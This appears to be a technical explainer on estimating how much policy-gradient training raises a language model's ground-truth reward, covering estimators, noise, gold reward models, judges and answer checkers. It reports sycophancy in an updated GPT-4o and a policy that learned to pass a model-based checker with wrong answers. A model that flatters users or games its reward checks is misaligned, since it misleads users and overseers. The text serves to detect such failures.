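# Measuring how much policy-gradient training raises a language model's ground-truth reward

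## What is measured: ground-truth reward before and after training

Policy-gradient training is a form of reinforcement learning that developers apply to a language model after it has learned to write. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use the method to make chatbots more helpful and to improve their mathematics and programming. The score rarely measures exactly what developers want, so a higher score does not prove that the model improved. Evaluators therefore grade the model before and after training with a second measure that they accept as the truth, and the difference between the two grades is the gain.

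When someone pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send, the letter and the question together are the prompt, and the chatbot's reply is the output. The same prompt can lead to many different replies, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and the software draws one at random. Researchers call the model, seen as this set of probabilities, a policy. The initial policy is the model before reinforcement learning. The developer wants a reply that helps the person write a better letter, and the ground-truth reward scores how well a reply does this. Nobody can collect such a score for millions of replies, so training uses a proxy reward, such as a prediction of whether the user will click thumbs-up. Users sometimes click thumbs-up for flattery as well as for useful criticism.

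ChatGPT had roughly this problem in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI believes the new signals weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Tests before launch had mostly looked good, but none tracked sycophancy.

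Rule-based proxies are imperfect too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that rewards for mathematics typically do not check the intermediate steps of a solution, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete. A proxy can also move further from the ground truth during training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

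### The policy-gradient update

In each update the algorithm takes a small batch of training prompts, draws a few outputs for each from the current policy, and scores every output with the proxy reward. It compares each score with a baseline, meaning a typical score for that prompt. Then it shifts the weights so that outputs above the baseline become more likely and outputs below it less likely. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the version known as RLOO, for one prompt $x$ with $k$ sampled outputs $y_1,\dots,y_k$, as the average

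$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(R(x,y_i)-b_i\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the policy's probability of producing output $y$ on prompt $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of $y_i$ fastest. The baseline $b_i$ is the mean score of the other $k-1$ outputs. If four replies about the cover letter score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the best has a baseline of 0.37, so its gradient is weighted by 0.53, and the worst has a baseline of 0.6, so its gradient is weighted by −0.4. The score $R$ is the proxy reward, usually minus a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the initial policy's.

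The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the same idea in words, saying that the gradient determines which parameters contributed to an action and whether to make that action more or less likely. The formula does not include ground-truth reward. Ground-truth reward rises only to the extent that outputs with high proxy reward are also good, so an evaluator has to measure it separately.

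### Expected reward and gain

One reply tells an evaluator little, since the next might be much better or worse. The natural quantity for a single prompt is the average ground-truth reward over everything the policy might write, with each output weighted by its probability:

$$v(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r_G(x,y)\bigr],$$

where $r_G$ is the ground-truth reward. Averaging $v(x;\theta)$ over prompts gives the expected reward of the policy. The gain is the expected reward after training minus the expected reward before it.

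Two details need fixing before the gain is a definite number. Training involves chance, so the same recipe run twice ends at different weights. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights, $\theta_T$ the weights at the end of a run, and

$$d(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{runs}}\bigl[v(x;\theta_T)\bigr]-v(x;\theta_0)$$

the average improvement on prompt $x$ over all the runs the recipe could produce. The other detail is which prompts to average over. For the fixed set $S$ of training prompts, with $|S|$ members, the gain is

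$$G_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} d(x).$$

For the population $\mathcal{D}$ from which prompts come, including all the prompts that nobody has collected yet, it is

$$G_{\mathcal{D}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[d(x)\bigr].$$

$G_S$ and $G_{\mathcal{D}}$ can differ widely because the updates used only the prompts in $S$. If a policy memorised a superb answer to each training prompt and changed in no other way, $G_S$ would be large and $G_{\mathcal{D}}$ close to zero. Evaluating on more training prompts would not reveal the problem. Estimating $G_{\mathcal{D}}$ requires held-out prompts, which come from the same source but were not used in the updates.

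The literature uses both forms. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define the training objective as an average over a training set $S$, whereas Shang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, define it over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice both groups trained on a finite list of prompts, so which gain a reported number estimates depends on the prompts the evaluator scored rather than on the notation.

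$S$ and $\mathcal{D}$ also differ in practice. $S$ is a stored list, so an evaluator with enough computing time could score all of it, which nobody can do for $\mathcal{D}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" because the particular questions matter only as a means of learning about a skill. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, acknowledges that sometimes the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

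### The estimator and its errors

None of the expectations above can be computed exactly, so an evaluator replaces each with an average over a finite number of cases. With $R$ training runs, $N$ prompts and $K$ samples per prompt, the estimated gain is

$$\hat G=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl[r_G\bigl(x_i,y^{\text{after}}_{r,i,k}\bigr)-r_G\bigl(x_i,y^{\text{before}}_{i,k}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

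The formula subtracts one average from another, so the $k$-th output before training is not paired with the $k$-th output after it. The "before" outputs carry no index $r$ because every run starts from the same initial policy. An evaluator can therefore sample them once and reuse them. The small drawback is that any error in the "before" average then affects all the runs alike, and adding runs does not shrink it.

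The innermost average leaves sampling noise. If the policy wrote another ten replies to the cover letter, their mean would be slightly different. Wang calls this prediction noise. An evaluator can observe it directly by sampling again from the unchanged model. When *Projected Distillation* (2026) resampled single trained models, the scores on its larger test sets typically moved by about 0.006.

Averaging over $N$ prompts leaves prompt noise, which Wang calls data noise. Some prompts have more room for improvement than others, and a small selection may contain too many of one kind. This noise exists even for a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The random choice of questions gives each count a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model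 is better. Verma ran into the same problem when a ranking from a 36-item evaluation changed after the evaluation grew to 500 items. Scoring every training prompt removes prompt noise from an estimate of $G_S$, but some always remains in an estimate of $G_{\mathcal{D}}$.

Run noise comes from the outermost average. Runs with identical settings differ in their random seed, which determines things like the order of the prompts and the outputs sampled during training. Even runs with the same seed differ, because graphics processors do not perform every calculation in the same order each time. The effect is usually modest but can be drastic. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, and rewarded it only when it satisfied both. When the model rarely satisfied both at the start, about half the runs learned the two constraints and the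 other half learned neither. The mean gain of such a set of runs does not match the gain of any individual run.

Wang mentions training seeds as another possible source of prediction noise. When measuring a gain, it is better to treat variation between training runs separately, because resampling outputs from a finished model gives no information about it. *Projected Distillation* uses "evaluation seeds" for fresh outputs from one set of weights and "training seeds" for fresh sets of weights. A tight error bar over evaluation seeds shows that the measurement would repeat, but not what result another training run would give. Variation between runs can also be the larger source of noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the experimenters changed only the seed of a fine-tuning recipe, and the results varied between runs by about twice the usual error bar for the choice of test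 items.

The standard error puts a size on these errors. It is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole procedure many times, with fresh draws each time. For the mean of $n$ independent values with standard deviation $s$, it is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

so halving it takes four times as many values. Wang works out the case of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems: for a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. When $n$ is large, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

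A standard error depends on which draws the procedure would repeat. The standard error over prompts differs from the one over runs, and papers often report one without saying which. Miller warns against treating all $K\times N$ answers as independent observations, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another. The safe course is to average the samples for each prompt first, then compute the standard error from the $N$ prompt averages.

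### The Princeton protocol

Two studies from Princeton Language and Intelligence apply the estimator at a realistic scale. Both compare reward models by how much ground-truth reward rises when each is used as the proxy. A reward model is a network trained on examples of preferred and dispreferred answers to score outputs. Both studies take their prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, and train with RLOO. The ground truth in their main experiments is the score from one reward model, ArmoRM, which stands in for human judgement. Shang and colleagues use ArmoRM as a gold reward model, so no policy in those experiments trains on its scores. Razin and colleagues separate proxy and ground truth less strictly. They make one of their proxies by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores, and for comparison they also train on ArmoRM directly.

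| | Razin and colleagues | Shang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy, main experiment | Pythia-2.8B after supervised fine-tuning | Four models of about 1 to 3 billion parameters |
| Prompts in the training set | 8,284 | 9,808 |
| Outputs per prompt in each update | 2 | 4 |
| Length of training | 3 passes over the prompts | 2 passes over the prompts |
| Prompts scored for the reported gain | 500 training | 500 training, 500 test |
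| Outputs scored per prompt | 10 | 10 |
| Training runs per setting | 3 | 3 |

In the 2026 protocol, Razin and colleagues picked 500 training prompts and 500 test prompts at random and used the same prompts throughout. For each policy, they sampled 10 outputs per prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and averaged the scores over the 5,000 outputs in each subset. They then subtracted the initial policy's average from the trained policy's and reported the mean difference over three runs with different seeds. With four initial policies and 13 proxy reward models, the main experiment required 156 training runs. Their headline figures use the training prompts because their subject is optimisation. They also scored the test prompts but did not publish those results.

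Outputs stop at 512 tokens (word fragments) and come from sampling at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before sampling, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lowering the temperature might reduce sampling noise by making outputs less varied, but it would also change the policy being measured. In one of Miller's worked cases, going from temperature 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 with no change to the model. Because of the length cap, the measured gain applies only to replies of up to 512 tokens.

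Both papers report the mean and standard deviation across the three runs. The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary; the standard error of the three-run mean is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. Because every run uses the same 500 prompts, the standard deviation includes run noise and some sampling noise but no prompt noise. It would be just as small if those prompts happened to be unusually easy to improve on.

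### A gain worked by hand

Take three held-out prompts, two samples per prompt, and a ground-truth reward between 0 and 1. One training run produces these scores:

| Prompt | Before: samples | Before: mean | After: samples | After: mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Recipe | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Travel plan | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

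The mean reward is 0.4 before training and 0.6 after it, so the estimated gain is 0.2. The measured reward on the recipe prompt fell by 0.1, but this could easily be sampling noise, since the prompt's two samples after training differ by 0.4.

The standard error over prompts comes from the three gains in the last column, which differ from their mean by 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The squares of these differences sum to 0.14. Dividing by $n-1=2$ gives a variance of 0.07, so the standard deviation is 0.26, and dividing that by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a standard error of 0.15. This already includes the sampling noise, because each gain came from only two samples before training and two after. An estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.15 is weak evidence that this run would improve replies to other prompts, and with three prompts the standard error is itself a rough guess.

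Now suppose that two more training runs, scored on the same prompts against the same "before" samples, show gains of 0.15 and 0.25. The three-run mean is still 0.2. The standard deviation across runs is 0.05, so the standard error over runs is 0.03. The result, 0.20 ± 0.03, is fairly solid for these three prompts, apart from any error in the shared "before" samples. It is much too confident as an estimate for unscored cover letters, recipes and travel plans, because the extra runs reduced the run noise but added no new prompts.

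## Choosing what counts as ground-truth reward

Calculating the gain requires a ground-truth score for every output in the evaluation. The score can come from a gold reward model, human raters, a judge model that compares outputs, or a program that checks answers. For problems with one correct answer, a checking program is usually the best choice, because accuracy is easy to interpret and a person can measure the program's errors. For open-ended requests like the cover letter, a gold reward model is the most practical option, but evaluators should confirm important results with a different measure.

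### A gold reward model

Many experiments follow a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how hard a policy can optimise a learned proxy before true quality suffers. The effects were small, so each measurement needed many labels, and fitting a curve needed many measurements. Human labels were too expensive at that scale, so they used a large reward model in place of the human raters.

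In this design, the gold model first scores pairs of outputs written for the same prompt and marks the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons, trained proxy reward models on 90% of them, and kept the rest for validation. They then trained policies against the proxies and measured the gain by scoring the policies' outputs with the gold model. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually larger because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, so the gold model should also be too complex for the proxy to capture fully.

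The design makes ground-truth scores easy to obtain and repeatable. An evaluator can score any number of outputs at any point in training, which is how Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and later fall. The experimenter also knows exactly what the proxy was supposed to learn, so rater error cannot explain a disagreement between the proxy and the gold model.

A gain in gold reward does not establish that people would prefer the new outputs, because the gold model was trained on a limited set of human judgements and makes mistakes. As training changes the policy, its outputs may become unlike any in that set, making the gold model's scores less trustworthy. The proxy and gold model may also share mistakes. In the 2022 experiments both had the GPT-3 architecture, and if both score the same kind of bad answer too highly, the evaluation will count that answer as an improvement. The gold model's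 labels are also unrealistically consistent, because it always ranks a given pair of outputs the same way, whereas people often disagree. The design is better suited to studying how optimisation against an imperfect proxy behaves than to estimating how much users would benefit.

The two Princeton studies use the design differently. Razin and colleagues followed it closely in their main experiment. They set aside 33,135 UltraFeedback examples for reward modelling, relabelled the preferences with ArmoRM, and trained five proxies on different mixtures of these pairs and newly sampled ones. Shang and colleagues instead used 13 public reward models that other developers had trained on their own data. This is closer to what a developer does in practice, but it makes a small gain in ground-truth reward harder to interpret, because the proxy may measure quality poorly or may have learned a reasonable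 standard that differs from ArmoRM's.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

The raw score of a reward model has no natural zero or unit. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, under the assumption that the probability of preferring output $y$ to output $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its result. The spread of the scores also varies between reward models, so a raw gain of 0.1 might be large for one model and trivial for another.

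Scale also affects training, because training weighs the proxy reward against the KL penalty. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the best trade-off as making the penalty ten times weaker, so a proxy with widely spread scores lets the policy move further from its starting point. Differences between proxies that haven't been rescaled therefore partly reflect differences in the effective strength of the penalty.

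Razin and colleagues solve both problems with one recipe. They sample 500 training prompts, draw 10 outputs per prompt from the initial policy, and score all 5,000 outputs with each reward model. For each model they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of its 5,000 scores. During training and evaluation they replace every score $r$ with

$$\tilde r=\frac{r-\mu}{s}.$$

Normalisation subtracts the same mean from the scores before and after training, so the normalised gain is the raw gain divided by $s$, the standard deviation of the initial outputs' raw scores. For example, if the initial outputs have a mean raw score of 0.120 and a standard deviation of 0.040, and training raises the mean to 0.132, the raw gain is 0.012 and the normalised gain is 0.012/0.040 = 0.3.

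A gain of 0.3 therefore means that the average score rose by 0.3 standard deviations of the initial policy's scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, the new average is at about their 62nd percentile. The improvement on a single prompt is larger than this suggests, because $s$ includes differences between prompts, some of which score higher whatever the policy writes, as well as differences between outputs for the same prompt. For the Pythia-2.8B policy, Razin and colleagues report that the normalised ArmoRM score had an average variance of 0.256 within a prompt. Normalisation sets the total variance to 1, so about three quarters of it came from differences between prompts. The standard deviation within a prompt is $\sqrt{0.256}\approx0.51$, and a gain of 0.3 is about 0.59 of that. For a typical prompt, the average new output would be at roughly the 72nd percentile of the initial policy's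 outputs.

Some evaluators may prefer to divide by the within-prompt spread from the start. Razin and colleagues did this when they repeated their Pythia-1B experiment, and their main conclusions held. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one a paper used, since the same improvement could appear as 0.3 or 0.59. The unit also depends on the initial policy, so the same raw improvement gives a larger normalised gain for a policy that starts with very uniform replies than for one that starts with varied replies.

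When proxy and ground-truth rewards share a scale, an evaluator can compare how much each rises during training. Razin and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Pythia-1B against the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B, with ArmoRM as the ground truth. The proxy reward rose by 0.474 and the ArmoRM score by only 0.108. With GRM-Gemma-2-2B as the proxy, the proxy reward rose less, by 0.322, but the ArmoRM score rose more, by 0.176.

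### Human ratings

For open-ended tasks, human ratings come closest to measuring what developers want to know. They also avoid the risk that a proxy and a gold model make the same errors. The main obstacle is the number of ratings needed. In the main experiment of Shang and colleagues, human raters would have had to give 780,000 scores for the trained policies' outputs on training prompts alone. Comparing two policies directly takes fewer ratings, but detecting a small effect still takes many. If raters prefer the trained policy's output 52% of the time, that result lies two standard errors above 50% only after about 2,500 independent comparisons.

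Human ratings can be wrong too. A rater who reads quickly may miss a factual error or reward flattery, as ChatGPT users sometimes did when they clicked thumbs-up. Rankings based on human votes can also be fragile. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an analysis of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between pairs of model answers, which found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first.

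A better use of a limited rating budget is to test a cheaper measure against human ratings. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for answer checking. GPT-4o labelled thousands of answers as correct or incorrect, and two people independently labelled 1,000 of them. Agreement between GPT-4o and the people was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes GPT-4o a credible ground truth for whether two mathematical answers match, but the result does not carry over to the quality of cover letters, where human raters would disagree more with each other.

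### Win rates from a judge model

A judge model is a language model that reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the trained policy's output over the initial policy's. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall preference. Judges are much cheaper than people and can follow written instructions about what to value, and their win rates need no normalisation.

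The win rate differs from the gain because it ignores the size of each change. Suppose training makes 90% of replies better by 0.1 and the other 10% worse by 2. The win rate is 0.9, but the average reward has fallen by 0.11. Win rates alone can therefore miss rare, serious failures. The win rate also depends on which answers the trained policy is compared with. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against the answers in the dataset rather than those of the initial policy. To measure the effect of training this way, an evaluator needs one win rate from before training and one from after. The study also found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to gold scores fitted win rates well, which suggests that the two measures often move together.

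Judges have biases, and the usual error bars don't account for them. Messing had three judge models score 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges contributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, and disagreements about particular items added another 16.7%. Repeated scoring by the same judge contributed less than 0.5%. Adding more items does not remove the error from the choice of judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for such choices. Using three judges and three versions of the judging instructions, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

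These percentages describe an average score, and some of the error cancels when one average is subtracted from another to measure a gain. If a judge's scores are 0.1 too high both before and after training, the gain is unaffected. But a judge's bias toward a particular style does not cancel if training makes that style more common. For example, a judge that favours long answers will overstate the gain of a policy that has mainly learned to write more. An evaluator can look for this by comparing output lengths before and after training, and by rescoring the outputs with a judge from another developer.

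### Checking a result against a second ground truth

Both Princeton studies tested whether their conclusions depended on ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues repeated an experiment with GRM-Gemma-2-2B as the gold model instead. They again found that a proxy could rank every pair of outputs correctly and still produce slow progress, because its scores barely differed across the outputs the policy was likely to write. However, the property of a proxy that best predicted the gain changed with the gold model.

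Shang and colleagues checked their results in two ways. First, they swapped the roles of ArmoRM, the original ground-truth reward, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, originally a proxy, and trained new policies. Second, for each of 500 prompts, a GPT model compared one output from the initial policy with one from the trained policy, using a single training run per proxy. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The columns use different units, so only the order within each column is comparable.

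| Proxy used for training | Gain, ArmoRM as gold | Gain, Skywork 8B as gold | GPT-judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.457 | 0.466 | 0.737 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.403 | 0.330 | 0.733 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.402 | 0.471 | 0.755 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 0.390 | 0.533 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.348 | 0.416 | 0.701 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | −1.945 | −1.768 | 0.009 |

By all three measures, training against InternLM2-1.8B ruined the policy, and the GPT judge preferred its output on fewer than 1% of prompts. The other proxies helped by all three measures, but which helped most depended on the measure. With the Skywork gold model, the five largest gains all came from the other five Skywork proxies, which had ranked fifth to ninth under ArmoRM. Models from one series probably share some preferences and errors, so a gold model may favour policies trained against other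 models in its series. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the successful proxies' gains under the Skywork gold model had standard deviations of roughly 0.06 to 0.18 between runs, about ten times the spread under ArmoRM, and many of the differences between proxies were smaller than this variation.

The win rates support a similar reading. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.02. The twelve successful proxies had win rates from 0.695 to 0.755, so few of the differences between them are meaningful. Some disagreements between ArmoRM gain and win rate are too large for the sample of prompts to explain. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the proxy Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B gave a middling ArmoRM gain of 0.278 but the lowest win rate, 0.646, compared with 0.769 for the best proxy. Each win rate comes from one training run, so variation between runs could explain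 part of the disagreement.

A second ground truth is therefore useful for confirming that training helped or did serious damage, but close rankings often depend on which measure is used. The second model should come from a different developer and, if possible, have different training data, because agreement between two closely related models is weak evidence.

### Automatic checkers and their errors

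In mathematics and programming, a program can often decide whether an output is correct. For mathematics, a rule-based checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one, using hand-written rules about which expressions are equivalent. For code, the checker runs unit tests. The ground-truth reward is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, so the gain is a change in accuracy and needs no normalisation. Checkers are fast, and rule-based ones are consistent, but their mistakes distort the gain in ways an evaluator can calculate.

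Let $p$ be the true share of correct outputs. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The measured accuracy $q$ counts the correct outputs that pass and the wrong ones that slip through:

$$q=p(1-b)+(1-p)a=a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay the same during training, the first term cancels in the difference:

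$$q_{\text{after}}-q_{\text{before}}=(1-a-b)\,(p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}).$$

Constant error rates therefore shrink the measured gain. With $a=0.02$ and $b=0.10$, the measured gain is 0.88 times the true gain. A true rise from 0.40 to 0.50 appears as a rise from 0.372 to 0.460, which is a gain of 0.088 instead of 0.10. An evaluator who knows the error rates can divide the measured gain by 0.88 to recover the true gain, and must also divide the standard error by 0.88.

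Changing errors are more dangerous because they can create a gain from nothing. Suppose that $p$ stays at 0.40 but $b$ falls from 0.10 to 0.02, perhaps because the policy has learned to write answers in the format the checker expects. Measured accuracy rises from 0.372 to 0.404, a gain of 0.032 with no improvement in mathematics. In general,

$$q_{\text{after}}-q_{\text{before}}=(1-a-b)\,\Delta p+(1-p_{\text{after}})\,\Delta a-p_{\text{after}}\,\Delta b,$$

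where $a$ and $b$ are the rates before training and $\Delta$ marks the change in each quantity. If the true accuracy also rises to 0.50 in the example, the measured gain is 0.128, which is 28% too large.

Huang and colleagues measured how often real checkers make these errors. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, generated two answers per problem with various models, and compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's labels. The table shows the false-negative rates of three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column comes from a further test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance.

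| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

Many of the rejected answers are clearly correct. In one case the stored answer was $\pi/4$ and the model wrote 45°. On the easier datasets, the better checkers miss only about 5% of a true gain because of false negatives, but on WebInstruct-Verified the Hugging Face checker would record a true rise of 10 percentage points as less than 5 points.

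False positives were rare. At least 98% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. This precision does not give $a$ directly, because it also depends on the share of all answers that were correct. On DeepscaleR, the Hugging Face checker had a precision of 0.995 and a false-negative rate of 0.065. Those figures imply an $a$ of about 0.003 if 40% of the answers are correct, and about 0.04 if 90% are. Readers therefore cannot correct the gain if a paper reports only precision. Code checkers probably err in the opposite direction from mathematics checkers, since an incomplete set of tests will accept some faulty programs.

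The error rates also vary with the model that writes the answers. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker rejected more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. They compared different models, not one model before and after training. If the same pattern holds as a single policy improves, $b$ will rise and the checker will understate the gain. Learning the expected format lowers $b$, but an evaluator cannot assume that the two effects cancel.

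A language model can check answers more flexibly than rules can. Huang and colleagues built hybrid checkers that apply the rules first and pass only the rejected answers to a model. The best hybrid cut the false-negative rate on Skywork-OR1 from 12% to about 2% and kept precision at 98%. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with 13 model-based ones on 168 test cases, and trained policies with both kinds. A strong model-based checker mattered most when the answers were hard to verify. With 168 cases, an error rate near 10% would have a standard error of at least 2 percentage points, so the test can identify a poor checker but cannot rank good ones precisely.

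A model-based checker can become unreliable as a ground truth once a policy has trained against it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small checker until it beat its original version on stored answers, then used it as part of a hybrid training reward. After about 450 updates the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had found wrong answers that the checker accepted, so $a$ had risen far above its value in the earlier test. The training reward alone would have shown a large improvement, but the experimenters detected the problem because they also scored answers to 1,000 training prompts with GPT-4o at each checkpoint. With xVerify-3B, a checker that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score.

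The surest protection is to measure $a$ and $b$ on the policy's own outputs before and after training, by marking a random sample of each by hand and comparing the marks with the checker's verdicts. At a true accuracy of 0.40, a sample of 200 outputs contains about 80 correct ones from which to estimate $b$. With 200 outputs marked from each policy, a fall in $b$ from 0.10 to 0.02 would be a little over two standard errors, which is barely enough to expose the false gain of 0.032.

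## Choosing training prompts or held-out prompts

Measuring ground-truth reward on training prompts shows whether the optimiser raised it on the prompts used in training, and measuring it on held-out prompts shows whether the improvement carries over to new ones. A developer who trains a chatbot on 8,000 requests for writing help needs the held-out gain to know how well the chatbot will answer future users' requests. A researcher who wants to know why one proxy reward produces faster progress than another may learn more from the gain on training prompts.

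Shang and colleagues measured their headline gains on training prompts, despite the risk of memorisation, because these gains reflect optimisation without mixing in generalisation. If a proxy gives a small held-out gain, it may have moved the policy too slowly, or it may have moved the policy quickly towards answers that suit only the training prompts. The training gain is small in the first case and large in the second. The choice of prompts made little difference in their experiments, which they knew only because they measured both gains and found them nearly identical.

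### Reward variance and the speed of optimisation

A theorem by Razin and colleagues gives another reason to look at training prompts when studying optimisation. It sets a minimum on the time that policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount, and this minimum depends on the reward variance over the training prompts. Reward variance measures how much the proxy's scores differ across the outputs that the policy is likely to write for a prompt:

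$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Bigl[\bigl(r_P(x,y)-V_P(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $r_P$ is the proxy reward and $V_P(x)$ is its average over the policy's outputs.

The update rule weights each output by its score minus a baseline, so outputs with similar scores tend to change the policy very little. If four replies about the cover letter all score 0.5, every weight is zero and the policy does not change. If they score 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, it changes only slightly.

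A simplified policy makes the point exact. Take a single prompt, give every possible output its own adjustable number that controls its probability, leave out the KL penalty, and let training proceed in very small steps. The number for output $y$ then grows at the rate $\pi(y)(r_P(y)-V_P)$, and the expected ground-truth reward $V_G$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dV_G}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\bigl(r_P(y)-V_P\bigr)\bigl(r_G(y)-V_G\bigr).$$

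Every term contains the gap between an output's proxy score and the average proxy score. When these gaps are small, ground-truth reward rises slowly, even if the outputs differ greatly in true quality. For two equally likely outputs, a proxy that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16, and one that scores them 0.52 and 0.48 has a variance of 0.0004. Both proxies rank the outputs the same way, but ground-truth reward initially rises 20 times more slowly under the second.

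Real language models are harder to analyse because all outputs share the same weights. Razin and colleagues start from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. That alone would not settle the matter, since the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. They therefore prove that the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too, which keeps the gradient small for a long time. The weights then stay close to their initial values and the probabilities of the outputs barely change. As a result no expected reward can rise much, whether it is the proxy, the ground truth or anything else. The theorem puts this as

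$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{c}{L^2J^2}\cdot\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_0(x')\bigr]\Bigr)^{-1/3}.$$

Here $t_\gamma$ is the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by $\gamma$, and $\mathrm{Var}_0$ is the reward variance under the initial policy. $L$ is the maximum output length, and $J$ is the greatest sensitivity of the model's next-token scores to its weights during that time. The constant $c$ depends only on $\gamma$ and the strength of the KL penalty. Because of the cube root, dividing the average variance by 8 doubles the minimum time if nothing else changes.

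The formula averages the reward variance over the training prompts, $S$, but the bound holds for the reward on any prompt, so low variance on the training prompts also delays gains on held-out prompts. Training prompts give a cleaner test of the theorem's prediction, because held-out gains also depend on how well the changes from training generalize, which the theorem does not cover. In the main experiment of Razin and colleagues, initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward after one pass, and 0.83 with the rise in ground-truth reward.

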